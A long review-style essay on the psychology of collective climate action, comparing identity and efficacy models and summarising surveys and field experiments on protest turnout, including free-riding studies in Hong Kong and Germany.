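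Attachment to one's own group may still matter. The two kinds of identification correlated at .65 and, taken separately, were about equally related to action. Many of the activities on the questionnaire also had nothing to do with any particular group. Stronger evidence comes from comparing members with non-members. Identification with environmentalists predicted the easier kinds of action with a coefficient of about .50 among people in either kind of group, but only a non-significant .18 among people in no group. Hrabetz and colleagues suggest that members learn from one another what an environmentalist does, but the difference could also arise because groups give their members more opportunities to act.

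### Norms among neighbours

People can be attached to a neighbourhood without caring about the climate, so neighbourhood climate groups let researchers compare identity, norms and efficacy. Rees and Bamberg (2014), in *Climate protection needs societal change*, added norms to SIMCA and asked 538 people whether they intended to take part in a climate protection initiative in their neighbourhood. Identification, group efficacy and emotions all predicted this intention, but the strongest predictor was the participation norm, or people's sense that taking part was usual or expected. The norm fully mediated the effect of identification, so identification had no separate relationship with intention once the norm was included in the analysis.

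People who are attached to their neighbourhood may join its climate group because they think their neighbours are joining or would want them to. The same attachment might keep them away if they expected their neighbours to laugh at the group. SIMPEA would lead us to expect this when the group people identify with, here the neighbourhood, has no environmental purpose of its own. But people who already want to join may also assume that their neighbours do, in which case the correlation between perceived norms and intention to join would overstate the neighbours' influence.

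People's willingness to take part came from a guilty conscience rather than anger. Guilt makes sense when people see themselves as contributing to climate change, and a neighbourhood project to save energy has no obvious target for anger.

A later paper, *Collective climate action* (Bamberg, Rees and Seebauer, 2015), surveyed 652 students, 71 participants in a local climate initiative and 88 visitors to a climate event. Social identity was the core predictor of intention to take part. Participatory efficacy and the belief that one would be able to take part also predicted it consistently. The two studies are compatible if identification leads people to care what their neighbours do. They suggest that organisers may gain more from showing residents who has already joined than from persuading them that the project will succeed.

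### Strikes and civil disobedience

*To strike or not to strike* (Cologna, Hoogendoorn and Brick, 2021) provides evidence on people who have actually protested. It surveyed 638 students at two universities in Zurich, 30% of whom had attended a Fridays for Future strike. The students answered during lectures, so the sample included many with no particular interest in the strikes. More than half of the respondents placed themselves on the political left.

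The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which those odds multiply for each additional point on a scale, here from 1 to 6. The odds ratio for believing that the strikes were successful was 2.06, meaning that the odds of having taken part were 2.06 times as high for each additional point. If a student had a 30% chance of having attended, a similar student who rated the strikes one point more successful would have a chance of about 47%.

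| Belief or feeling | Odds ratio, has taken part | Odds ratio, plans to join the next strike |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys protesting | 2.33 | 3.30 |
| Thinks the strikes are successful | 2.06 | 2.83 |
| Trusts climate scientists | 1.46 | 0.88 (not significant) |
| Thinks own actions will influence others | 1.34 | 1.23 (not significant) |
| Trusts governments to act on climate change | 0.72 | 1.04 (not significant) |
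| Worries about climate change | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Thinks humans will succeed in reducing climate change | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.90 (not significant) |

The last row, the study's measure of group efficacy, is a poor test of SIMCA and SIMPEA, although it appears to contradict both. The group in the item was all of humanity, not the strikers. The item also combined the belief that humans can reduce climate change with a forecast that they will, and a student who is sure they will has less reason to protest. Cologna and colleagues advise other researchers not to use it again. Their question about the success of the strikes is much closer to group efficacy as the models define it, and it was one of the two best predictors. But students answered after the strikes, so taking part may have convinced them that the strikes were working.

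The researchers did not measure identification with the strikers, an omission they call a strong limitation. Their measure of enjoyment probably captured some of it, because it included enjoying being part of a movement. The result for trust in governments is easier to interpret, because students who expected politicians to deal with the problem had less need to strike.

These students only had to leave the building to join a strike, but civil disobedience is more demanding. For *Predictors of willingness to support and engage in nonviolent civil disobedience*, Ansah, Badullovich and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,303 American adults. Group efficacy, anger, identification with climate activists, descriptive norms and exposure to liberal news media all predicted willingness to support such protest and engage in it. The survey therefore supports both SIMCA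 and SIMPEA outside the usual samples of students and activists. Rees and Bamberg's work on neighbourhoods did not find a role for anger. The results may differ because people who break the law in protest usually have somebody to blame.

A survey in Australia found a sharper difference between conventional and radical action. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood* followed 1,427 supporters of climate action over a year, although only 42% answered the final questionnaire. The coefficient linking identification to conventional action was .23, compared with .12 for radical action, which included breaking the law. For group efficacy, the coefficients were .17 and .01. These coefficients describe differences between people rather than changes within the same person.

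The strongest predictor of both kinds of action was collective victimhood, the belief that supporters of climate action have suffered more than its opponents (.28 and .30). So even in a cause without clear victims, people who think their own side has suffered more are more willing to act. The figures for radical action call for caution, because only 3.9% of the sample scored above the midpoint of the scale, and more radical respondents tended to believe less in human-caused climate change and to like their opponents more. A few careless respondents who gave middling answers to everything could have contributed to this odd pattern, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

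### How four students became activists

Surveys of committed activists can make identity look like the reason they joined. For *Psychological Determinants of Collective Action for Climate Justice*, Bührle and Kimmerle (2021) interviewed four German students about how they came to work for climate justice groups. Only one described anything like a politicized identity at the start. Two had joined because friends or roommates invited them, and several had wanted to meet people. They also remembered feeling angry and responsible, and believing that a group could achieve something. None mentioned joining out of guilt or solidarity with people already suffering from climate change.

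By the time of the interviews, all four spoke of their groups as "we", and the interviewer sometimes had to ask whether they had done something themselves or other members had. Four people are too few to show how activists usually begin, and these four were recalling their motives afterwards. But their accounts fit the German survey by Hrabetz and colleagues, in which identification with environmentalists predicted action mainly among people who already belonged to a group.

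## Does belonging to a group create the belief that it can act, or the reverse?

The four German students already believed that a group could achieve something before they had much of an activist identity. In SIMCA, identifying with a group comes first and makes people more confident in its power. If that order is right, organisers can concentrate on making newcomers feel part of the movement and expect confidence to follow, but if confidence comes first, they need to show outsiders early on that the movement can get things done.

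### The encapsulation model

In *Social Identities Facilitate and Encapsulate Action-Relevant Constructs*, Thomas, Mavor and McGarty (2012) compared SIMCA with their own alternative, the encapsulation model (EMSICA), in which injustice and group efficacy lead people to form a group identity. Suppose the woman deciding about the climate march has never thought of herself as part of a movement. She reads about a flooded village, feels outraged, and thinks that people who share her outrage could force the government to act. When she meets some of them, she begins to think of them and herself as "we". Their outrage and confidence are now part of what it means to belong, so the identity "encapsulates" them. Outrage and confidence should then influence what she does mainly through her identity.

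The researchers tested both models on 305 people in Australia. Of these, 100 were members of the public approached at places such as bus stations and an airport, and the rest were psychology students or members of a university community. Participants read about Water for Life, a United Nations campaign for safe drinking water in developing countries, and ticked a box to say whether they supported its aims. They then rated how strongly they identified with its supporters, how outraged they felt, how much they thought the campaign could achieve, and how willing they were to act, for example by signing a petition or attending a rally.

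SIMCA fitted the answers well. Identification had an indirect effect on willingness to act of .11 through outrage but only .05 through efficacy, and the latter was not statistically significant. The strictest version of EMSICA, in which outrage and efficacy influence action only through identity, fitted badly. Once the researchers added a direct path from outrage to action, EMSICA fitted about as well as SIMCA. In this version, the indirect effects through identity were .29 for efficacy and .18 for outrage. The same answers therefore made efficacy look like a minor link between identity and action in one model and an important starting point in the other.

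Neither result is strong evidence for a particular order. Adding a path because a model fits badly is bound to improve the fit, so the revised EMSICA passed an easier test than a model specified in advance would have. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledged that their setting may have favoured EMSICA. Many participants were probably hearing of the campaign for the first time, so they would have been forming any identity as its supporters while they filled in the questionnaire.

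### Why one survey cannot settle the order

A simplified example with invented numbers, leaving out injustice, shows the problem. Suppose a survey finds a correlation of 0.5 between identification and efficacy, 0.5 between identification and action, and 0.4 between efficacy and action. A regression that includes both predictors gives these coefficients:

- identification: (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.40
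- efficacy: (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.20

The calculation is the same whichever predictor comes first, and the order affects only how we interpret the correlation of 0.5 between them. If identification causes efficacy, identification has an indirect effect on action of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If efficacy causes identification, efficacy has an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. Both models reproduce all three correlations exactly, so a larger survey would not help us choose between them.

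They nevertheless imply that organisers should do different things. The table shows how much action would increase, in standard deviations, from the direct and indirect effects combined.

| What an organiser manages to do | Increase in action if identification comes first | Increase in action if efficacy comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Raise identification by one standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Raise group efficacy by one standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.40 |

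A leaflet that makes people more confident in the movement would be as useful as a summer camp that makes them feel part of it, but only if believing that the group can act leads people to feel they belong to it.

Adding injustice to the models lets researchers test how well SIMCA fits, but a good fit shows only that identification can account for the correlation between injustice and efficacy, not that identification came before either of them. EMSICA with all its paths included can reproduce any set of correlations, so Thomas and colleagues had to test a stricter version.

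### Evidence from experiments and panels

Thomas and colleagues describe experiments from 2010 in which van Zomeren, Leach and Spears found that group efficacy led to identification. Van Zomeren had helped develop SIMCA two years earlier, but he and his co-authors concluded that efficacy leading to identification might explain the correlation between them better than the reverse. In experiments by Swaab and colleagues in 2007, a shared identity led people to develop a shared understanding, and a shared understanding led them to form an identity. These experiments did not concern protest, but they make it less likely that the influence runs in only one direction.

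Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally*, followed a nationally representative panel in New Zealand, including 2,574 members of disadvantaged groups and 13,367 members of advantaged ones. In both sets of people, a stronger group identity predicted later increases in perceived injustice, belief in the group's efficacy and support for collective action. This favours SIMCA's order, and the sample is much larger and more varied than most in this research. But identity can predict later efficacy beliefs even if those beliefs also predict later identity, so the finding doesn't count against EMSICA.

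The panel gave less support to another part of SIMCA. A sense of injustice helped to explain why people with a stronger identity later became more supportive of collective action, but efficacy did not. Identifying with a group seems to have made people more confident in it, but that confidence does not seem to have made them more supportive of protest. One possible reason is that confidence rises and falls with events, so its effects fade before the next questionnaire. Another is that confidence matters less than SIMCA assumes.

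People who identify strongly with a movement may also judge its success differently. *If it matters for the group then it matters to me*, a longitudinal study of activists opposed to the Iraq war, found that activist identity was linked to intentions to protest partly through the belief that protest would serve the group's goals. After the movement failed to get the troops withdrawn, activists with a strong identity attached less importance to influencing government decisions. If they had come to value other results, such as keeping the movement together, they could still see their protests as effective, and identity would sustain their belief in the movement even while it was failing to win its main demand.

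The evidence suggests that belonging to a group and believing it can act strengthen each other. Which comes first may depend on where a person starts. Somebody who has belonged to a movement for years will judge its prospects as a loyal member, much as SIMCA describes. An outsider has no such loyalty, and may first be attracted by a sign that the movement can win. Researchers have not tested this directly, for example by comparing newcomers and long-standing members of the same movement over several years.

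### A week at a climate camp

Bleh, Masson and colleagues (2024), in *From imagination to activism*, studied people at two week-long events that might change both beliefs. One was a climate camp in Germany in August 2019, attended by about 1,000 people. The other was an online conference a year later on visions of a just and sustainable society. The researchers compared questionnaires that 169 people at the camp and 273 at the conference answered just before and just after the event. They questioned some participants again five months after the camp and 13 months after the conference.

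The researchers wanted to know whether being able to picture a better society makes people more willing to work for it. Many participants were already activists, so the researchers asked about their willingness to make demanding commitments, such as breaking the law and living with the consequences. They measured how much each person changed during the event, then checked whether people who changed more in one respect also changed more in others.

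At both events, people who came away with a clearer picture of a better society tended to have gained confidence in the movement and to identify with it more. Those whose confidence or identification had grown became more willing to act. When the researchers tested confidence and identification separately, each linked the clearer picture to willingness to act. When they put both into the same model, the indirect effect through confidence was no longer significant at either event, but the one through identification was still significant at both.

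The camp result doesn't show that efficacy is unimportant. The confidence interval for its effect ran from −.02 to .38, so the data were compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, was only 13% for efficacy, so a camp study of this size would miss an effect as large as the one estimated about seven times in eight. But the power figure adds little to the interval, because the researchers calculated it from their own estimate, and a non-significant estimate nearly always gives low power.

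To increase statistical power, Bleh and colleagues combined the two events into a sample of 442 people. Both indirect effects were now significant and almost equal, at .06 for efficacy and .05 for identification. The larger sample may not be the only reason, because the combined analysis also averaged each person's answers instead of correcting for measurement error. With averaging, the correlation between changes in identification and changes in willingness was .36, compared with about .55 when each event was analyzed separately. The correlation for efficacy stayed about the same. The two paths therefore became more equal mainly because identification looked weaker, and it remains uncertain which matters more.

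The researchers thought their findings pointed towards EMSICA's order, in which a vision of a better society makes people more confident in the movement and therefore more attached to it. The study gives little support for this because its model placed efficacy and identification side by side and did not test which came first. The questionnaires before and after the week would look the same whether a camper first gained confidence in the movement or first felt part of it. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home.

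At the camp, people who came to imagine a better society more clearly, but did not gain confidence or feel closer to the movement, became less willing to act. Imagining a better society may discourage people if it only reminds them how far away it is. At the 13-month follow-up to the conference, imagination no longer predicted confidence or identification with the movement. This follow-up took place during the pandemic, when there were far fewer climate protests. Even then, people whose confidence or identification had grown since the conference began were more willing to act.

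### How a group can make its members feel in control

Group-based control theory, which Fritsche and other psychologists developed, offers an explanation of how belonging could lead to a sense of power. People need to feel that they can influence what matters to them. When they feel powerless as individuals, they can recover some sense of influence by thinking of themselves as members of a group that can act. If the group is part of who they are, its ability to act counts to some extent as their own.

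A group serves this purpose only if it seems agentic, with members visibly and effectively pursuing its goal. The theory therefore includes both causal directions. A group's apparent ability to act attracts people who feel powerless, and belonging to it then makes them feel more capable.

*Striving for group agency* (Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker, 2015) reports three experiments with German students that tested these ideas. In the first, 93 students wrote about an important situation in which they had either lacked control or been in control. Each then named four groups they belonged to: a task group such as a work team, an intimate group such as a family, a social category such as a nation, and a loose association such as people waiting for the same bus. Students who had recalled a lack of control identified more with their task group than the other students did (2.75 compared with 2.46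 on a four-point scale), but identification with the other three groups did not differ significantly. Even the students who had recalled a lack of control still identified much more with their intimate group than with their task group.

Students who identified more with their task group also believed more in what it could do. The researchers concluded that lacking control had strengthened identification, which had in turn strengthened group efficacy. The experiment supports the first step better than the second, because the researchers randomly assigned the writing task but not identification. The link between identification and efficacy is therefore a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire. Even the first step has another possible explanation, since students who had just felt powerless may have named a different task group, one they were already close to.

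In the other two experiments, students rated groups that they might join. In the second, 47 students chose between large and small versions of organisations such as political parties and environmental groups. Feeling powerless seemed to increase the appeal of small groups among students who thought small groups were better at acting, but the crucial result was not statistically significant (*p* = .08, above the usual threshold of .05). The results were clearer in the third experiment, in which 78 students saw photographs of people who did or did not appear to form a real group. Those who had recalled feeling powerless were more attracted to the real groups if they thought the members were working towards a shared goal. A group's apparent status made no such difference.

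All three experiments compared people reminded of their weakness with people reminded of their strength, so it is possible that feeling powerful makes groups less attractive and feeling powerless has no effect. Stollberg and colleagues think this unlikely because people reminded of their strength in an earlier study responded much like those given a neutral topic. The samples were also small, so the theory needs better evidence.

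### Do powerless people prefer groups that want change?

A group shows its power more clearly when it changes something than when it keeps things as they are. Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas (2024) therefore predicted in *To change, but not to preserve!* that people who feel powerless will follow their group's norms more closely when those norms call for change. Other psychologists expect threatened people to cling to the existing order, because it makes the world seem more predictable.

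The researchers reminded German students of either their helplessness or their power, then asked for their views on three proposals about university life, such as student mobility. Supposedly, 82% of German students supported one proposal, which made it the group norm, while about half or fewer supported the other two. The researchers presented the proposals either as a change or as a way of preserving current practice. In the first experiment, with 177 students, the predicted pattern did not appear in the sample as a whole. An additional analysis found it only among those who identified strongly with German students.

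The second experiment, with 178 students, tested a prediction that the researchers had registered in advance, and the results for willingness to act supported it (*p* = .033). Students who felt powerless were more willing to act for change that their group supported than for less popular proposals to preserve the status quo. But their willingness to act for the change their group supported was not significantly higher than that of students who had just recalled feeling powerful (*p* = .133).

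The averages also suggest a simpler interpretation, that students who felt powerless preferred change whether or not their group had endorsed it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their willingness to act for change at 4.51 when it was the group norm and 4.40 when it wasn't. For preserving the status quo, the average was 3.89 in both cases. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that feeling powerless always makes people conservative, but it gives weaker evidence that the students were acting as members of a group. Supporting a proposal about student mobility is also much easier than joining a political movement.

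### From the group's power to one's own

Raising group efficacy, the belief that "we can", may also raise self-efficacy, the belief that "I can". Jugert and colleagues (2016) found that belief in a group's efficacy increased people's intentions to act for the environment by increasing their belief in their own efficacy. *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes* (Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which reminding people of an effective group they belonged to made them more confident in themselves by making them more confident in the group.

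If the woman deciding about the march sees that the movement has won something, she may feel less helpless and more willing to act, even though her presence would make no more difference than before.

People can also discover a group's power by taking part. The psychologists John Drury and Stephen Reicher developed the elaborated social identity model to explain how events in a crowd change the people in it. Clarke and Drury (2026) summarise the process in *Enacting desired change in the present*. A crowd may begin as separate groups, such as students, trade unionists and people who have just come to watch. If the police use force against all of them, they have reason to see themselves as one group facing a common opponent. They then expect help from people they would once have seen as strangers, and actions that once seemed wrong or impossible may no longer seem so. When they act together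 successfully, for instance by holding a street, they have direct evidence of what they can do.

SIMCA and EMSICA differ on whether identity or confidence in the group comes first, but action is the result in both. In Drury and Reicher's model, action is also a cause, and people may acquire both their identity and their confidence after they begin to protest. Protesters who have just learned what they can do together then have more reason to come back.

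Clarke and Drury interviewed 16 people who took part in Chile's 2019 uprising, which began when students in Santiago refused to pay higher transport fares. The authorities responded with tear gas and pellet guns, and the protests spread across the country. Participants recalled coming to see themselves as a common "we" against the authorities, which they associated with the slogan "Chile woke up". Many people organised neighbourhood assemblies. Thirteen of the 16 described parts of their involvement as already living the change they wanted, and said or implied that the protests had shown them other ways to organise society.

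All of them had been politically active before, so they already had some political identity. They were also looking back after about five years, and researchers who recruit through activist contacts are unlikely to meet many people who went home discouraged. The uprising led to a vote in favour of writing a new constitution, but voters later rejected two drafts, and the constitution inherited from the dictatorship remains in force. A crowd can therefore give people good evidence that they can organise and look after one another without showing that they can achieve their political aims.

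### When the group is a nation or a populist movement

For anyone who hopes to build a particular movement, the main limit on all this is that a group does not need good aims to make people feel powerful. Stollberg and colleagues suggest that violent extremists may attract people who feel powerless because breaking every rule conspicuously shows that a group can act. They also cite experiments in which reminding people of their lack of control made them favour their own group more and express more prejudice.

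In some of those experiments, people who felt powerless gave more support to their nation. The researchers' own study found no such effect for social categories, including nations. They attribute the difference to the earlier participants having only one group in mind, whereas their own participants could choose among four. If so, people turn to whichever capable group comes to mind most easily. Most people think about their nation far more often than about a climate campaign, so they are more likely to turn to their nation unless campaigners have already reached them.

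Populists offer a group that almost anyone can join. They describe society as a struggle between "the people", who share a single will, and a corrupt elite. Such a group has a goal, an opponent and a claim to be able to win, which is what powerless people look for according to group-based control theory. Hoppe and colleagues cite surveys in which people who felt less in control of their lives were more likely to support radical populist parties of the left or right.

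Their own three experiments, with 733 participants, tested whether thinking like a populist makes people feel more in control. Participants argued against raising Germany's retirement age to 75. Some had to claim to speak for a united people whom a corrupt elite had ignored, while others had to present their view as one among many. In the first two experiments, those who argued as populists felt slightly more in control, but only after the researchers adjusted for how comfortable people were with the arguments. The simpler tests they had planned in advance showed no significant difference. The adjustment is also questionable, because arguing as a populist had made people less comfortable.

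In the third experiment, participants wrote slogans, and those who wrote populist ones were more confident that their slogans would persuade people. This held with or without the adjustment. But they did not feel significantly more in control overall, and reminding them of their powerlessness did not strengthen the effect, although the researchers had predicted it would. None of the experiments found a significant increase in the control that people attributed to their group, and the explanation depends on that increase. Participants answered the questions about their group last, which may have hidden it. The experiments also measured only how populist thinking affects people who are told to try it, so they don't show that feeling powerless makes anyone a populist.

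There is better evidence that strong identification can support movements with very different aims. *Examining the Antecedents, Prevalence and Trajectories of Reactionary Collective Action Intentions* (2025) followed 54,561 New Zealanders of European descent over nine years and examined their willingness to act for movements that increase inequality by advancing the rights of already advantaged groups. It linked this willingness to strong ethnic identification, conservatism and a preference for hierarchy between groups, among other characteristics. Someone who feels powerless about the future of a coal-mining town could therefore find the same sense of strength in a campaign to replace the mine or in one to keep it open.

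## Must people think that their own participation matters?

Groups that look capable attract people who feel powerless, but they can also seem not to need more help. In SIMCA, confidence in the group motivates people to act, though it could just as well lead the woman deciding about the climate march to free-ride.

Yet surveys usually find that people with more confidence in their group are more willing to act. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, by van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas, explains this without appealing to identity or anger. It proposes that people act when they have participatory efficacy, the belief that their own participation makes a difference. Someone who thinks that the movement can win, and that taking part would help it win, cannot use the movement's strength as an excuse to stay home.

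In three correlational studies with different samples and causes, participatory efficacy predicted collective action independently of people's belief in the group or in themselves. But the belief may follow the decision to act, since people who have already decided to march have good reason to tell themselves that it will be worthwhile.

### What one more person adds

An ordinary participant adds little to a campaign's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that growing from 1,000 to 10,000 campaigners raises that chance from 20% to 50%. The 9,000 newcomers together add 30 percentage points, so each adds an average of 30 / 9,000 = 0.0033 percentage points, or one chance in 30,000.

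Whether that chance justifies giving up a Saturday depends on whose benefit the woman counts. If the new law is worth €100 to her, one chance in 30,000 of bringing it about is worth a third of a cent. If it is worth €100 to each of a million people, the same chance is worth about €3,300 in total. Olson conceded that a large enough benefit could justify joining, and the benefit is much larger for people who care about others.

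The average is also misleading if success depends on a threshold. Suppose the chance of success stays at 20% until the campaign has 5,000 members, then jumps to 50%. The woman makes a difference only if exactly 4,999 other people join. She doesn't know how many will, so her expected contribution depends on her estimate. In the table, her estimate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500.

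| Number of others she expects | Chance that she is the 5,000th member | What she adds to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,500 | 1 in 113,000 | 0.0003 percentage points |
| About 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.024 percentage points |
| About 6,500 | 1 in 113,000 | 0.0003 percentage points |

News that more people are joining therefore makes her participation more useful while the campaign is short of the threshold, and less useful once it is safely past. If she thought every total from 1,000 to 9,999 equally likely, the figure would again be 0.0033 percentage points.

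Recruiting helps too. If she brings four friends who would otherwise have stayed at home, the five of them add about 0.017 percentage points. If each newcomer inspires half a person more to join, on average, and those people do the same, each newcomer eventually adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 people to the total, which doubles the figure.

Her participation matters much more if she fills a role that few others can. Suppose she is a lawyer, and without her the campaign's chance of success would fall from 50% to 49%. She adds one percentage point, 300 times as much as the average newcomer. But this holds only if nobody would replace her. If another lawyer would have volunteered the next day, she adds little more than one day's work.

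### Feeling that one counts

Questionnaires measure whether people feel that their participation matters, which may have little to do with how much they contribute. Someone who helps carry a banner at a march and makes new friends there may feel sure that she makes a difference, even if the march would have gone almost the same without her. People can also underestimate their contribution. The member who keeps the accounts may feel superfluous when the group could not keep running without him.

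People can also come to believe that their own participation matters by reasoning that "if everyone like me stayed at home, the march would fail." The march would indeed fail if all 50,000 marchers stayed at home, but each person decides only whether they themselves go. Someone who is thinking as "we" may not notice the difference, or may not care about it. In that case, participatory efficacy would partly be a sign of identification with the movement.

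People are sometimes right to think that their own participation matters. A neighbourhood project with 20 members may well need another person to run its stall, which could help to explain why *Collective climate action* linked participatory efficacy to people's intentions to join local climate initiatives. Bamberg, Rees and Seebauer recommend more research on how people's sense of identity interacts with their weighing of costs and benefits. Studies of a small project and a mass march would test this interaction under very different conditions.

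The online conference on visions of a just society allowed a stricter test of participatory efficacy, because Bleh and colleagues could compare changes in it over the week with changes in willingness to make costly commitments. Participants whose participatory efficacy grew tended to become somewhat more willing (a correlation of .20), but the correlation for group efficacy was .40. The two beliefs also tended to grow together, with a correlation of .57. Putting these figures into the two-predictor formula from the previous section gives coefficients of about .42 for group efficacy and −.04 for participatory efficacy.

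This is the opposite of what one would expect if confident people act because they think that they personally matter, since adding participatory efficacy to the analysis should then remove the connection between group efficacy and willingness. The researchers' own model, which tested whether either belief linked a clearer picture of a better society to greater willingness, gave a similar result. The indirect effect was .19 through group efficacy and .00 through participatory efficacy. The confidence interval for the latter, −.06 to .06, was narrow enough to exclude a large effect.

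The conference is still only one event, and most participants had probably decided long before it whether their own efforts were worthwhile. Participatory efficacy could matter more to someone considering their first march.

### Confidence in oneself, the group or the tactic

People can also doubt that marching works, however many take part. Lucarini and colleagues compared this kind of belief with group efficacy and personal control. They measured personal control with statements such as "My life is determined by my own actions". Their data come from 2012, when Chilean students were protesting for free, good-quality education and Italy was going through a financial crisis and austerity. The Chilean participants were all students, while the Italian participants had an average age of 38.

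The table shows how many points willingness to act rose or fell, on a seven-point scale, for each one-point increase in a belief. The researchers held the other beliefs, identity and anger constant.

| Belief | Normative action, Chile | Normative action, Italy | Non-normative action, Chile | Non-normative action, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I control my own life | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.11 |
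| Our group can bring about change | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Normative action works | 0.06 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Non-normative action works | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Personal control mattered little, except that Italians who felt more in control of their lives were less willing to break the rules. This fits the idea that people turn to disruption when they feel they have nothing to lose. In both countries, people with more confidence in the group were more willing to take normative action, though the link was much stronger in Chile. Willingness to take non-normative action depended on whether people thought it worked.

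The largest figures need some caution because one of the Italian survey's measures of whether people think non-normative action works comes close to measuring willingness. It was the statement "I would support illegal actions" if they improved Italians' conditions. Respondents in both surveys also answered only once and reported their intentions rather than their behaviour.

The researchers did not measure participatory efficacy, though they suggest it for future studies, so the weak results for personal control do not count against it. A woman may feel fully in charge of her life and still think that one more marcher makes no difference. But the results suggest that general encouragement to "believe in yourself" is unlikely to draw many people to a march.

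### The Hong Kong experiment

If people free ride, they will be less likely to attend a protest when they expect more people to be there. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by changing people's expectations of turnout just before a real protest. Hong Kong's democrats marched every 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China. The marches had sometimes worked. In 2003, about half a million people turned out against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it.

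A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go. The students also guessed how many of the other participants were planning to go and how many actually would, and earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% were planning to go or thought it more likely than not. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three questionnaires.

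Some students had guessed less than 17% and others more, so the message raised some students' expectations and lowered others'. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately.

| Student's earlier guess | Effect of the message on expected turnout among the students | Attended, without the message | Attended, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 percentage points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
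| Above 17% | Down 9.5 percentage points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to go when they learned that more of the others were planning to, and more likely to go when they learned that fewer were. Combining the two results, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's chance of attending by about 0.55 percentage points.

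Only 37 students attended, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The increase in the bottom row would disappear if eight students in the comparison group had attended instead of one. The decrease in the top row is significant only at the lenient 10% level. But the results point the same way in two separate sets of students. When the researchers randomly reassigned the message 10,000 times, differences as large as the real ones came up about as rarely as the standard tests implied.

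The other worry is that attendance was self-reported, in a city where admitting to protest might be risky. The researchers checked whether students answered sensitive questions differently when the method hid each person's response. Hiding responses did not significantly change how many supported independence for Hong Kong, a far more radical position than joining a legal march. More students did admit to supporting violence, so the method could reveal hidden views. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the results either, because students who took the message as a hint that they ought to march would have gone more often when the figure was higher than they expected.

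### Why a bigger crowd might keep people away

Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for three reasons. One is free riding, where students stay home because they expect the march to be big enough to impress the government without them. This is supported by the finding that more altruistic and cooperative students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

Fear may also have played a part. Students thought a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown.

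The last reason concerns identity. People show more commitment by joining a small march than a huge one, so those who want to show what they stand for have more reason to go when few others will. Among students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they thought had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views. In a survey of 59 people who joined the 2017 march, 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they believed the march would produce political change. Under SIMCA, we would expect identity to motivate people to march, but here its effect may be strongest when the movement looks weak.

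Students may have felt more needed when they expected a smaller march, which would be consistent with participatory efficacy. But the experiment did not test this belief, because the researchers did not ask students whether they thought their own presence could change the result.

### The same experiment at a climate strike

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, applied the Hong Kong design to the global climate strike of September 2019, when Fridays for Future invited adults to join for the first time. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after it. About 11%, or roughly 166 people, took part in their own city, so the sample included many more protesters than the Hong Kong study. Each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's own chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points.

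The estimate has weaknesses. About 41% of the people who completed the first questionnaire did not complete the last, and because of technical problems, participants reported their attendance more than ten weeks after the strike. But it agrees closely with the Hong Kong estimate, even though the participants in this study were mostly ordinary citizens in a democracy where few would have feared a crackdown. Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023) gives more mundane reasons why people stay away, such as discomfort in crowds and packed trains, and the thought that the protest will be big enough without them.

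Perino (2023), in *Insights from Recent Survey-Based Experiments*, reports that in the same study, people who expected a higher turnout were more likely to take part, so an ordinary survey would have led to the opposite conclusion. Only the change in expectations that the researchers caused had a negative effect on participation. A likely explanation is that people who care about the climate have friends who care too, so they expect a large crowd and also join it. The same problem could affect both Rees and Bamberg's finding about neighbourhood norms and the correlation between group efficacy and action.

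If expecting a higher turnout discourages people from joining, protests grow less than organisers might hope. Suppose a shocking news report would bring out another 10% of the population if nobody thought about what others would do. If people correctly foresee the eventual increase, *x*, and each percentage point of it lowers turnout by 0.67 of a point, then *x* = 10 − 0.67*x*, and turnout rises by only 6 percentage points. If each point instead raised turnout by 0.67 of a point, then *x* = 10 + 0.67*x*, and turnout would rise by 30. These figures are only illustrative, because the German estimate applies to fairly small changes.

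### When does other people's participation encourage?

Before the Hong Kong experiment, many economists assumed that people are more likely to join a protest if they expect others to join. This assumption is sensible because a larger crowd makes it less likely that any one person will be arrested, anger may be more satisfying when many people share it, and people want to be able to say that they were there when the movement won. Many people are also willing to contribute to a shared goal only if others do their part.

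Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the protest. Cantoni and colleagues expect larger numbers to discourage people mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests but might suppress large ones. Where every protest is illegal and a crackdown is certain, larger numbers should encourage people to join, because a bigger crowd mostly offers safety. Larger numbers should also encourage people in a single uprising that will either topple a regime or fail, because they can't leave the work to a later march.

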